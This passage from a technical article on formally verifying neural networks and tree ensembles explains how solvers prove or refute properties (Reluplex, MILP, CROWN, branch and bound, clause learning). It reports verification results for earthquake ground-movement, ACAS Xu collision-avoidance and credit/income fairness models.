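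Roy and colleagues also give every query an exact mathematical meaning, which they formalised in the proof assistant Agda. Tools still check whether some input makes all of a query's assertions true, so whoever writes the query must still negate the expectation by hand. At VNN-COMP 2026, every benchmark in the main track came with a version 2.0 file. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of these files, and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not support.

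### Vehicle and CAISAR

Two higher-level languages do the negation automatically. The author writes a "for all" statement, and a compiler turns it into queries.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) demonstrate *Vehicle* on a network that steers a car along a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings, c and b, in metres from the centre of the road, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, v. A separate proof shows that the car stays on the road if the network has this property:

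> for all c and b between −3.25 and 3.25, v + 2c − b is between −1.25 and 1.25

The expression can leave its interval at either end, so Vehicle produces two queries. It also handles the rescaling, in which the network receives (c + 4)/8 instead of c, and likewise for b, so both inputs run from 0.09375 to 0.90625. If x0 and x1 are the rescaled readings, the upper violation becomes v + 16·x0 − 8·x1 ≥ 5.25, which few people would recognise as coming from the original expectation. Vehicle translates any counterexample back into metres, and can also turn the same statement into a training objective.

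Some expectations can't be disproved by a single input. One example is that every applicant whom a lending model refuses should be able to win approval by raising their income by at most 10%. This is a "for all" statement with a "there exists" inside it. Its negation is that some refused applicant would still be refused after *every* such rise. That is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so a solver can't establish it by finding one. Vehicle rejects such statements and reports which part caused the problem.

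CAISAR comes from the CEA, a French public research body, and builds on an existing platform for verifying ordinary software. Its tutorial states property 3 as a "for all" goal and sends the same goal to two solvers, Marabou and nnenum. Marabou doesn't accept "or", so CAISAR splits goals that contain it into parts and combines the answers. The rescaled bounds in the tutorial still had to be entered by hand. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes CAISAR as following the path that software verification took earlier, from single-purpose tools to platforms that break large properties into smaller ones. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, CAISAR works with many more solvers than Vehicle. Vehicle's advantages are that it can catch mismatched input sizes before solving starts and pass a result on to a larger proof about the surrounding system.

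### Proofs that prove nothing

A precondition that no input can meet makes every query unsat. For example, if i1 in the three-input network can't exceed 1 and someone adds the condition i1 ≥ 2, the solver will "prove" both that o is never negative and that o is always negative.

Hardware engineers call such proofs vacuous. In 1997, IBM researchers in Haifa reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new chip design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the assumptions about its environment.

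Rescaling is an obvious way to make this mistake with trained models. If someone enters the distance in property 3 as at least 1,500 feet, but the file limits x0 to its rescaled range, which ends at about 0.68, every network passes. Cutting off an input range can have the same effect. Kumar's groundwater depths go down to 6.05 metres, and if the input range had stopped at 5, any model would have satisfied the deep-groundwater property.

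The first remedy is to give the solver the precondition without the model and ask for any input that satisfies it. This is usually quick, since there are no ReLUs or trees, and it catches all the mistakes above.

A second check is to try to prove the opposite property by leaving the postcondition un-negated in the query. Any input in the range produces an output that either meets the postcondition or breaks it, so at least one of the two queries should be satisfiable. If both are unsat, the constraints contradict one another. This check also catches some encoding errors, such as the mistaken bound u = 0.5 from the previous section if the precondition fixes the inputs at (1, 0, 0). When the second query is sat, the solver returns an input on which the model does what the author wanted. Inspecting that input can reveal further mistakes. For example, an aircraft speed of 0.4 feet per second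 suggests that somebody has mixed up the units.

In two-copy queries, the second check can pass even when the encoding is wrong. The opposite of the monotonicity query requires p ≤ p′ and f(x) ≤ f(x′), which two identical inputs satisfy. If a typo forced p and p′ to be equal, the property would be trivially true and the check would still pass. Requiring p′ to exceed p by some minimum amount avoids this.

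Neither check detects a precondition that is much narrower than the author intended. In property 4 of the ACAS Xu set, the intruder is directly ahead and moving away. Katz and colleagues express this partly by setting the intruder's relative heading to exactly 0, which excludes an aircraft whose course differs by a thousandth of a radian. An author can find such gaps by listing a few situations the sentence should cover and testing whether each meets the precondition.

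A proof can be meaningful even when few recorded examples meet its precondition. Only four of Kumar's 7,291 sites meet the precondition about distance and weak shaking, and none of the four slid. But infinitely many possible sites meet it, and a proof would cover all of them.

### Expectations that cannot hold together

People usually want several things from a model. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) defines a specification as a set of properties, all of which the network must satisfy. A given model can be checked against them one at a time. If two properties conflict, no model can satisfy both, so retraining won't help.

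Two properties of single inputs conflict if some input meets both preconditions and no output would satisfy both postconditions for it. A solver can test this without the model. When the postconditions mention only outputs, two small queries are enough:

1. Is there an input that meets both preconditions?
2. Is there an output that meets both postconditions?

A yes followed by a no means that the properties conflict. For example, ACAS Xu property 3 forbids the advice "clear of conflict" and property 6 requires it. No output satisfies both, so the two are compatible only because property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and property 6 when it is at least 12,000 feet away. Properties 1 and 6 both apply when a slow intruder is more than about 56,000 feet away, but they don't conflict. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" to at most 1,500 and property 6 requires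 it to be the lowest score, and a network can easily satisfy both.

The author needs to test every group of properties whose preconditions share an input, not just every pair. For example, the postconditions y1 < y2, y2 < y3 and y3 < y1 are compatible two at a time but impossible together.

Requiring monotonicity can create a conflict between properties that apply to different inputs. Suppose one expectation requires a positive score whenever the shaking is below 0.4 g, another forbids a positive score above 0.5 g, and a third requires that stronger shaking never lower the score. No model can meet all three, even though the first two never apply to the same site. To find the conflict, the author can pick two sites that differ only in shaking, at 0.35 g and 0.55 g, and treat their scores as unknowns s and s′. The expectations become s > 0, s′ ≤ 0 and s ≤ s′, which have no solution. A solution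 would have shown only that the expectations are compatible for those two sites.

Finding one function that satisfies every expectation in a set proves that the set is consistent, even if the function is useless. Kumar's four properties are consistent because a model that predicts "no sliding" everywhere satisfies all four. Ruling out such a model requires adding an expectation that it violates, such as a positive score at certain sites known to have slid.

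The same technique reveals redundant properties. Kumar's fourth property repeats the one about distance and weak shaking, but only for nearly flat ground. Every input that meets its precondition also meets the broader property's precondition, so proving the broader property proves both. Kumar kept the narrower one because, if the broader one fails, checking it shows whether the model goes wrong even on nearly flat ground.

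## How does a solver show that no counterexample exists?

To prove a property, a solver has to derive a contradiction from the constraints in the query. It does this by computing bounds that hold across the whole input range. If the bounds are too loose to rule out a counterexample, the solver splits the query into cases and computes tighter bounds in each.

### A proof for the small network

The three-input network from the first section needs both steps. The expectation is that o is at least −i1, so the negation is that o + i1 is below 0. The query is:

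- i1, i2 and i3 each lie between 0 and 1
- v1 = ReLU(i1 − i2)
- v2 = ReLU(2·i2 + i3)
- o = v2 − v1
- o + i1 < 0

If the first four lines force o + i1 to be at least 0, the last line contradicts them and the query is unsat.

The quickest attempt uses only the ranges from the first section. Since v1 lies between 0 and 1 and v2 between 0 and 3, o is at least −1. Since i1 is at least 0, **o + i1 ≥ −1**. This bound doesn't rule out a counterexample, because separate ranges don't include the link between v1 and i1.

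Linear inequalities can. The triangle around v1 has the upper edge v1 ≤ (i1 − i2 + 1)/2, and v2 is simply 2·i2 + i3 because its unit is always active. Substituting both gives:

- o + i1 = 2·i2 + i3 − v1 + i1
- o + i1 ≥ 2·i2 + i3 − (i1 − i2 + 1)/2 + i1
- o + i1 ≥ 0.5·i1 + 2.5·i2 + i3 − 0.5

The right-hand side of the last line is smallest when all three inputs are 0, so **o + i1 ≥ −0.5**. This bound is closer, but still negative.

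The solver now splits on v1. Either the unit is active and v1 equals i1 − i2, or it is inactive and v1 equals 0:

- Active: o + i1 = 2·i2 + i3 − (i1 − i2) + i1 = 3·i2 + i3
- Inactive: o + i1 = 2·i2 + i3 − 0 + i1 = i1 + 2·i2 + i3

No input is negative, so neither expression can be negative. Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so no counterexample exists and the property holds.

The solver needs the linear equations as well as the split. If it used only ranges, the active case would still allow v1 = 1 together with i1 = 0, and the bound would stay at −1.

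### Why the number of cases can explode

The solver needed only one split for the small network, but each of the aircraft networks has 300 ReLUs, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. A result from complexity theory makes it unlikely that any method can always finish after checking only a few cases.

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

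To show that a problem is this hard, it is enough to rewrite another NP-complete problem as an instance of it. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, does this with formulas such as:

> (X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) and (not X2 or X3 or X4)

Deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes such a formula true is a classic NP-complete problem called 3SAT. The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and copies the formula piece by piece:

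- "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "x or y or z" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z), which is 0 if all three are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- "and" becomes the sum of the three bracketed parts, which is 3 only if all of them are true.

The inputs could also take values such as 0.4, which are neither true nor false. To exclude them, each input x gets an extra output, ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The solver must find an input that makes every extra output 0 and the sum 3. The input (0, 1, 1, 0) does, so the formula is true when X2 and X3 are true and the other two variables are false. The network has 11 ReLUs. Its size grows in proportion to the formula's length, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such formula quickly.

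Katz and colleagues published the first proof of this kind in their Reluplex paper, but it had mistakes. To keep an input x close to 0 or 1, they required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) to be at most ε, for a very small ε. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out that this expression is 0 at x = 0.5, so the requirement excludes nothing. They also found a gap in the argument that the problem is in NP. The natural evidence for a "yes" answer is the counterexample itself, but the proof had not ruled out counterexamples with too many digits to check quickly.

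Sälzer and Lange filled the gap by using a list of which ReLUs are active as the evidence instead. Given this list, the network is linear, and linear programming can either find a counterexample of manageable length or show that there is none that fits it. The difficulty is therefore entirely in choosing which ReLUs are active. With no ReLUs, or a fixed number of them, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

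Restricting the network's shape doesn't make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends this to the simplest kind of postcondition, that the output never exceeds a threshold, and shows that the problem is hard for every threshold. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete even for deep networks only four neurons wide.

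Proving a property means showing that no counterexample exists, and Bollig classes this problem as coNP-complete. A counterexample is always short evidence that a property is false, but no known kind of evidence is always short when the property is true. A proof by cases may have to go through exponentially many cases.

These results describe the worst case, in which a network encodes a logic puzzle. Most queries on networks trained for practical use need far fewer cases than the maximum. Katz and colleagues needed 52,080 splits to prove ACAS Xu property 3 for 42 networks, an average of 1,240 per network. Property 1, which concerns distant and slow intruders, took about 37,000 splits per network for the 41 networks where they could prove it. The solver ran out of time on the other four, which had the same number of ReLUs. A user therefore can't tell from a network's size how long a query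 will take, and no known verifier is fast on every query.

### Repairing before splitting: Reluplex

Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to postpone each split for as long as possible, in the hope of never needing it.

The simplex method gives every variable a provisional value and then repairs violated constraints one by one. Reluplex also stores the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. In an example from the paper, a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the query asks for an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. All values start at 0:

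1. The output is too small, so Reluplex sets it to 0.5.
2. The output no longer equals the sum of the two units, so Reluplex raises the output of the first unit to 0.5.
3. That unit now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible for a ReLU, so Reluplex raises its input to 0.5.
4. The unit's input must equal x, so x becomes 0.5. The other unit's input becomes −0.5, and its output is correctly 0.

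All constraints now hold, and Reluplex has found a solution without splitting on either unit.

When a query has no solution, the simplex method eventually reaches a violated bound that it can't repair. In the active case of the small network, o + i1 equals 3·i2 + i3 and has to fall below 0. Only lowering i2 or i3 could achieve that, but both are already at their minimum, so the simplex method reports that the case is impossible.

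Before the split, the repairs on the small network would repeat in a cycle, because correcting v1 pushes o + i1 back up to 0 and lowering o + i1 makes v1 wrong again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it after the fifth, a limit Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. It also tightens the bounds as it goes, which can show that a ReLU has only one possible case. On the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

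### Mixed-integer programming

A MILP solver proves the same result differently. It first lets a, the 0/1 variable that marks v1 as active or inactive, take any value from 0 to 1, which gives the triangle. It then minimizes o + i1 and gets −0.5, at a = 0.5. Since a must be 0 or 1, the solver next minimizes o + i1 separately for each value. The minimum is 0 both times, so o + i1 is never negative.

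MILP solvers can sometimes avoid a split by adding a *cutting plane*, an inequality that is true in every real case but false for some of the extra points that the triangle allows. For the small network, v1 ≤ i1 is a cutting plane. It holds when v1 is inactive, because v1 is then 0 and i1 is never below 0, and when v1 is active, because v1 is then i1 − i2, which is never above i1. The cutting plane makes i1 − v1 non-negative, and o + i1 equals 2·i2 + i3 + (i1 − v1), so the property follows without a split.

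This doesn't conflict with Gokavarapu's proof that the triangle is the smallest convex region. That proof uses only the sum i1 − i2, whereas the cutting plane uses i1 on its own. Large networks have a huge number of possible cutting planes, and the hard part is finding the few that help.

In an early test of MILP, Katz and colleagues gave the commercial solver Gurobi eight simple queries about the aircraft networks. Gurobi quickly solved the three that needed no splitting and ran out of time on the other five.

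Newer verifiers use MILP selectively. *NeuralSAT*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, describes a verifier of the same name that tries MILP first when the network's layers are small. On other networks, it uses small MILP problems to check whether a particular ReLU can change case. If the ReLU can't, the verifier never has to split on it.

### Bound propagation: CROWN and α-CROWN

Solving a linear program for every case is slow when a network has many thousands of units. Bound propagation needs only multiplication and addition, which graphics processors do quickly.

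In the CROWN method, the verifier draws one straight line above each unstable ReLU and one below it. It then works backwards through the layers from the quantity being bounded, replacing each ReLU with one of its two lines, until only the inputs remain. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line if the ReLU has a positive coefficient and the upper line if the coefficient is negative. For example, the calculation that gave −0.5 for the small network replaced v1 with the upper edge of the triangle because v1 has the coefficient −1 in o + i1.

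The upper line is always that edge, but there is a choice of lower line. Any line v1 ≥ α·(i1 − i2) is valid if the slope α is between 0 and 1. The choice matters for another expectation about the small network, that o never exceeds 3. Replacing v1 with its lower line gives:

> o ≤ 2·i2 + i3 − α·(i1 − i2)

With α = 1, the right-hand side is 3·i2 + i3 − i1, which can reach 4. With α = 0, it is 2·i2 + i3, which never exceeds 3, so the expectation holds.

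The optimised form, α-CROWN, improves the final bound by adjusting the slopes of all the ReLUs with gradient ascent, much like the procedure that trains networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time and the proof will still be sound.

Duong and colleagues compare several shapes that a verifier can use to enclose a ReLU. One is the zonotope, which for a single ReLU is the strip between two parallel lines. For the small network, with s1 standing for i1 − i2, the shapes give these bounds:

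| Description of v1 | o + i1 is at least | o is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Interval, 0 to 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Zonotope, s1/2 to s1/2 + 1/2 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| CROWN with α = 1 | −0.5 | 4 |
| CROWN with α = 0 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Triangle, solved by linear programming | −0.5 | 3 |
| Exact ReLU | 0 | 3 |

The interval is the crudest shape, but it gives a better upper bound on o than the zonotope does. A verifier can compute several bounds and keep the tightest, since all of them are valid. But none of the enclosures can prove that o + i1 is at least 0, however well the verifier chooses its lines, so the proof still requires a split or a cutting plane.

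### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines quick bounds with splitting. Let m be a number that is negative exactly when an input is a counterexample, such as o + i1 for the small network. The method keeps a list of cases that might still contain a counterexample:

```
function verify(query):
    cases = [the whole query, with every ReLU open]
    while cases is not empty:
        if time has run out: return timeout
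        c = remove one case from cases
        b = lower bound on m in case c
        if b >= 0:
            continue            # c contains no counterexample
        x = the input where the bound is lowest
        if m is negative when the model runs on x:
            return sat, x
        if c has no open ReLU:
            solve c exactly by linear programming
            if there is a solution x: return sat, x
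            continue
        r = an open ReLU in c
        add "c with r active" and "c with r inactive" to cases
    return unsat
```

On the small network, with CROWN for the bounds, it runs as follows:

| Case | Lower bound on o + i1 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | −0.5, at (0, 0, 0) | The model gives o + i1 = 0 there, so this is a false alarm. Split on v1. |
| v1 active | 0 | Refuted |
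| v1 inactive | 0 | Refuted |

The list is now empty, and the answer is unsat.

The verifier saves work by refuting cases early. If the bounds refute a case after fixing 20 of 300 ReLUs, the verifier has ruled out 2²⁸⁰ combinations at once. How early this happens depends heavily on the order of the splits. To choose the next split, NeuralSAT quickly estimates the bounds that would result from splitting on each unfixed ReLU and picks the ReLU that improves them most.

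A verifier can also split the input ranges instead of the ReLUs. Duong and colleagues do this for networks with few inputs, because narrower ranges tighten all the bounds at once. An image with thousands of pixels has too many ranges to split, so for image networks they split the ReLUs.

Splitting inputs can fail to prove easy properties, including the one about the small network. Suppose the verifier cuts the cube of inputs into boxes with sides of 0.1. In the box that touches (0, 0, 0), i1 − i2 can still be positive or negative, and the triangle gives a lower bound of −0.05. With sides of 0.01, the bound is −0.005. Smaller boxes bring the bound closer to 0 but never to 0, so the search never ends, although a single split on v1 finishes the proof.

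The verifier α,β-CROWN takes its name from α-CROWN and from β-CROWN, which improves the bounds after a split. If v1 is active, for example, o equals 3·i2 + i3 − i1. Over the whole cube this can reach 4, at (0, 1, 1). That input doesn't belong to the active case, where i1 must be at least i2, but plain bound propagation takes no account of this. In β-CROWN, the verifier adds a multiple of the missing condition:

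> o ≤ 3·i2 + i3 − i1 + β·(i1 − i2), for any β of at least 0

In the active case, the added term is never negative, so the bound still holds. With β = 1, the right-hand side becomes 2·i2 + i3, which is at most 3. According to its developers' description in Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, as well as MILP for smaller networks.

### Learning from refuted cases

Plain branch and bound treats every case separately. If it refutes a case because two particular ReLUs can't both be active, it may have to repeat that refutation in thousands of other cases. Conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in solvers for logical formulas, avoids the repetition by turning the reason for a refutation into a new rule, called a clause.

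Duong and colleagues built NeuralSAT around this idea. One of their examples amounts to four rules about five ReLUs:

- If v1 is active, v2 is active.
- If v2 is active, v4 is active.
- If v1 is active and v5 is inactive, v3 is active.
- v3 and v4 are not both active.

Suppose the solver makes v5 inactive in its third decision and v1 active in its sixth. The first three rules then make v2, v4 and v3 active, which breaks the last rule. The solver traces the contradiction back to v5 and v1 alone, and learns a new rule that if v5 is inactive, v1 is inactive. It then returns to the third decision, skipping the fourth and fifth, and uses the new rule to make v1 inactive without guessing.

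A rule that mentions fewer ReLUs excludes more combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. If a contradiction depends on three particular choices, ruling out those three together removes one eighth of all combinations, whether the network has 30 ReLUs or 300.

A small proof by NeuralSAT shows how the rules work together with the bounds. The network has two inputs, x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2, and the property is that the output x5 never exceeds 0:

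- x3 = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)
- x4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- x5 = x4 − x3 − 1

The initial bounds allow x5 to reach 1, so NeuralSAT first assumes that x4 is inactive. The output is then at most −1, which rules out a counterexample, so NeuralSAT records that x4 must be active in any counterexample. Then x1 + x2 is at least 1, so the sum inside x3 is at least 0.5. This makes x3 active too, and NeuralSAT doesn't need to split on it. With both units active, x5 equals 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. This rules out the only remaining case, so NeuralSAT returns unsat.

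If a search seems stuck, NeuralSAT discards its decisions and restarts in a different order, but keeps the rules it has learned. Duong and colleagues report that learning and restarts together increased the number of problems solved on one difficult benchmark by 53%. Restarting would help little in plain branch and bound, which has no learned rules to keep.

PICID, the verifier by Isac and colleagues, extracts its rules from proofs. When linear programming refutes a case, it yields a weighted sum of constraints that cannot be satisfied (the basis of the certificates in a later section). PICID includes in the rule only the solver's decisions that contributed to that sum. If the sum uses a bound that the solver derived earlier, PICID traces that bound back to what it was derived from in the same way.

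For instance, suppose the small network had dozens of other ReLUs feeding other outputs, and the solver had fixed many of them before trying v1 active. The refutation would still use only the decision that v1 is active, the equations for v1, v2 and o, the input ranges and the negated property. PICID would therefore learn that v1 is inactive in every counterexample and never try the active case again, whatever it decided about the other units.

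Learned rules don't make up for slow or loose bounds. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT fourth.

### Which methods can return "unknown"

A single round of bounds from intervals, zonotopes, CROWN, α-CROWN or the triangle with linear programming may leave a query unsettled. If the lower bound on m is negative but the verifier finds no counterexample, it has to return "unknown". All of these methods would return "unknown" for the expectation that o is at least −i1, even though it is true.

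Methods that can split on every ReLU are complete, at least in exact arithmetic. Reluplex, MILP and branch and bound all have a finite number of cases to check, and linear programming can decide each case once every ReLU in it is fixed. Clause learning only removes cases that contain no counterexample, so it doesn't affect completeness. These methods can still run out of time or memory. NeuralSAT reports "unknown" and "timeout" as separate answers.

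The guarantee depends on the network having a finite number of linear pieces. A sigmoid has no linear pieces, so a verifier can only split its range into shorter stretches and bound the curve more tightly on each one. This works if the property holds by some margin. If m can reach exactly 0, the bounds may keep approaching 0 without ever reaching it, as they did with input splitting on the small network. Accepting a small error avoids this problem. In their paper on the exponential function, Isac and colleagues cite a proof that computing a network's possible outputs to within a chosen tolerance is NP-complete for any activation function with a limited slope.

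No complete method can exist for some questions. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, and a verifier can unroll it only for a fixed sequence length. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLU units and a sigmoid output, whether some input sequence, however long, gives an output above one half. A verifier for such networks must limit the sequence length or leave some queries unanswered.

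## What have such checks found in models trained for practical tasks?

Researchers found that most of the properties they checked in a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks held. Models trained on earthquake, credit and census data did much worse, and many violated every property they were checked for, even when their test accuracy was good.

### Ground movement in the Christchurch earthquake

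Kumar's models predict lateral spreading, in which shaking weakens wet soil and the ground slides sideways towards a river bank or other free face. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The ground moved more than 0.3 metres at 42% of them. An earlier XGBoost model trained on these data was about 84% accurate, yet for some sites it predicted less risk as the shaking grew stronger. Kumar used a solver to check the four expectations introduced earlier across the whole range of inputs:

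- **Deep groundwater:** the model never predicts sliding where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.
- **Shaking:** stronger shaking never lowers the score.
- **Distance:** the model never predicts sliding more than 2.5 kilometres from a free face with shaking below 0.35 g.
- **Flat ground:** the same as the distance property, but only for slopes below 0.1%.

Kumar trained XGBoost models and explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which sum scores from lookup tables. Some had monotone constraints, which allow an increase in a feature to move the score in only one direction.

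| Model | Test accuracy | Deep groundwater | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| XGBoost, monotone in three features | 69.3% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | 70.5% | violated | proved | violated | violated |
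| EBM, monotone in all four features | 67.2% | violated | proved | proved | proved |

The most accurate model in the table could violate all four properties because accuracy depends on where the test sites are. Only four sites in the dataset meet the precondition of the distance property, so a model can get that region wrong and lose almost no accuracy. Training also does little to correct the model there, so its scores come mostly from thresholds that suit sites elsewhere. In the solver's counterexample, the groundwater is 1.73 metres deep, the free face is 2.501 kilometres away, the slope is 0.05% and the shaking is 0.33 g. The model's score is 0.169, which means a 54% probability of sliding.

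The counterexample for deep groundwater looks even more marginal, with a depth of 5.001 metres and a probability of 52%, but another, at 5.65 metres, has a probability of 91%. Kumar also repeated the check with seven thresholds from 3 to 6 metres, and the model failed every time. The failure at 6 metres implies the others, since a site deeper than 6 metres is also deeper than all the other thresholds.

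A sat answer here proves only that at least one input deeper than 5 metres violates the property, not that the model is wrong about every deep site. Kumar's paper overstates this at one point, saying that verification proves that "any input" deeper than 5 metres violates the property.

Training XGBoost with a monotone constraint fixed the shaking property. Kumar proved this in two ways, first using two copies of the model and then checking it tree by tree, which was much quicker. The quicker method suits this model because XGBoost applies the constraint as it builds each tree.

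The other three properties still failed because a monotone constraint controls the direction of a feature's effect but not its size. One counterexample, with groundwater at 5.014 metres, a free face 11 metres away and shaking of 0.33 g, scores 0.221. Deeper groundwater can only lower this model's score, but here the reduction is too small to outweigh the effect of the nearby free face.

The EBM with constraints on all four features came closest to satisfying all four properties. It failed only one, for which the solver found a counterexample: a site with groundwater at 5.003 metres, a free face 3 metres away, a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g, where the model gave a 50.3% probability of sliding. Kumar calls this a thin margin, but the solver returns any counterexample, which may not be the worst. If the model is monotone in all four features, a steeper site with stronger shaking must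 score at least as high, and perhaps much higher. The model's accuracy is also modest, at 67.2%. Always predicting "no sliding" would satisfy all four properties and be right for 58% of the sites.

Kumar then compared 33 variants of these models and found none that combined accuracy above 80% with full compliance. This comparison covered only the shaking property and used samples rather than proofs. Kumar took 120 sites, varied the shaking at each while keeping its other features fixed, and looked for places where the score fell. Any fall is a violation, so the samples can show that the accurate variants failed, but they can't prove that the others passed. The results also don't show that accuracy and physical consistency must conflict, since another way of training might achieve both. The test sites come from the same earthquake as the training sites, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect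 patterns specific to Christchurch.

Engineers often look for faults like these with SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among its features. Kumar applied it to the counterexample at 5.65 metres, where the free face was 1.21 kilometres away, the slope was 4.86% and the shaking was 0.51 g. The contributions were:

| Feature | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Distance to free face | +1.67 |
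| Shaking | +0.61 |
| Slope | +0.52 |
| Groundwater depth | −0.12 |

An engineer might well find this reasonable, because the site is fairly steep and the shaking is strong. Groundwater depth comes last, although it should have ruled out sliding. SHAP correctly shows that depth lowered the score slightly, but it can't show how much depth *should* matter. SHAP was more useful for the shaking property. A plot of SHAP values for many sites shows the contribution of shaking dropping between 0.42 and 0.52 g, and researchers had noticed the fault in the earlier model from a similar pattern.

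### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Some properties apply to only one network, so there were 171 combinations of property and network. They proved the property in 130 of these, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time on five. The times below are totals for the queries that finished.

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Hours |
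|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
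| 6. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Property 3, which covers a narrow range of distances and directions, took about 11 minutes per network to check. Property 6, which covers intruders 12,000 to 62,000 feet away in most directions, took 50 hours for a single network. The check of property 7, which covers every distance and direction, timed out.

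Nearly all the refutations concern property 2, where the expectation turned out to be wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. If that advice was to turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable.

Property 8 failed because of a fault in the network. The solver found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

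Katz and colleagues also tested one network for local robustness around five arbitrary inputs. Around one of them, the advice could change when the rescaled inputs moved by up to 0.05, but not when they moved by up to 0.025. Around another, the advice stayed the same for changes of up to 0.1. Proving this took four hours, while proving it for changes of up to 0.01 took six seconds.

All these results concern single pieces of advice. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision. The networks have since become a standard test for verifiers and were still among the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues used at VNN-COMP 2026.

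### Fairness in credit and income models

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) checked 25 small networks for the strict version of individual fairness, with race, sex or age as the protected attribute. The networks predict credit risk, income or whether a bank's customer will open a deposit account. Sixteen came from Kaggle, a site where people share models and data.

When Biswas and Rajan gave the queries directly to a general-purpose SMT solver, it settled only one network within a 30-hour limit. They then divided the input range into as many as 16,000 parts. Within a small part, many ReLUs are always inactive, and deleting them makes the query easier without changing the answer. This method settled 19 of the 25 networks in 30 minutes each, and a longer run with smaller parts settled three more. **All 22 were unfair**, and the other three remained undecided.

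Biswas and Rajan report a counterexample in which two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week differ only in race, but the network puts them in different classes. This is a violation, though few such people exist. A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a network that fails only in rare cases like this from one that discriminates widely.

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, therefore measured how much of the input range they could prove fair. They tested the same 25 networks and seven others that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, some of them much larger. Their tool bounds the outputs for both values of the protected attribute and splits the input range where the bounds are inconclusive. It found counterexamples in all 32 networks, usually within a minute, but the results varied widely. They proved 99.8% of the input range fair in one credit network and found nine counterexamples,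 but in one income network they could prove only 19% fair and found more than 71,000 counterexamples.

A count of failed regions can make a network look less fair than it is. In another credit network, Biswas and Rajan's method had found a counterexample in 194 of 201 input regions, but Kim and colleagues proved that the network treats at least 58% of its more than 435 trillion possible inputs fairly. The method stops at the first counterexample in each region, so a region counts as failed even if the network treats most of the inputs in it fairly.

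These percentages weight every possible input equally, including inputs that describe people who are unlikely to exist, so the share of real applicants whom a network treats fairly could be higher or lower. Kim and colleagues note that their method could weight the inputs by how common they are.

Tree ensembles allow a similar measurement, because they divide the input range into boxes with a constant output. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, use a solver to find pairs of boxes that contain counterexamples. They can stop the search at any time and still have an upper and a lower limit on how much of the range is unfair. They also point out that looser definitions, which let the two people differ slightly in income or another continuous feature, make violations inevitable if the model's decision depends on that feature at all, because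 two people just either side of the decision boundary will get different results. They avoid this by checking only people about whom the model is sufficiently confident.

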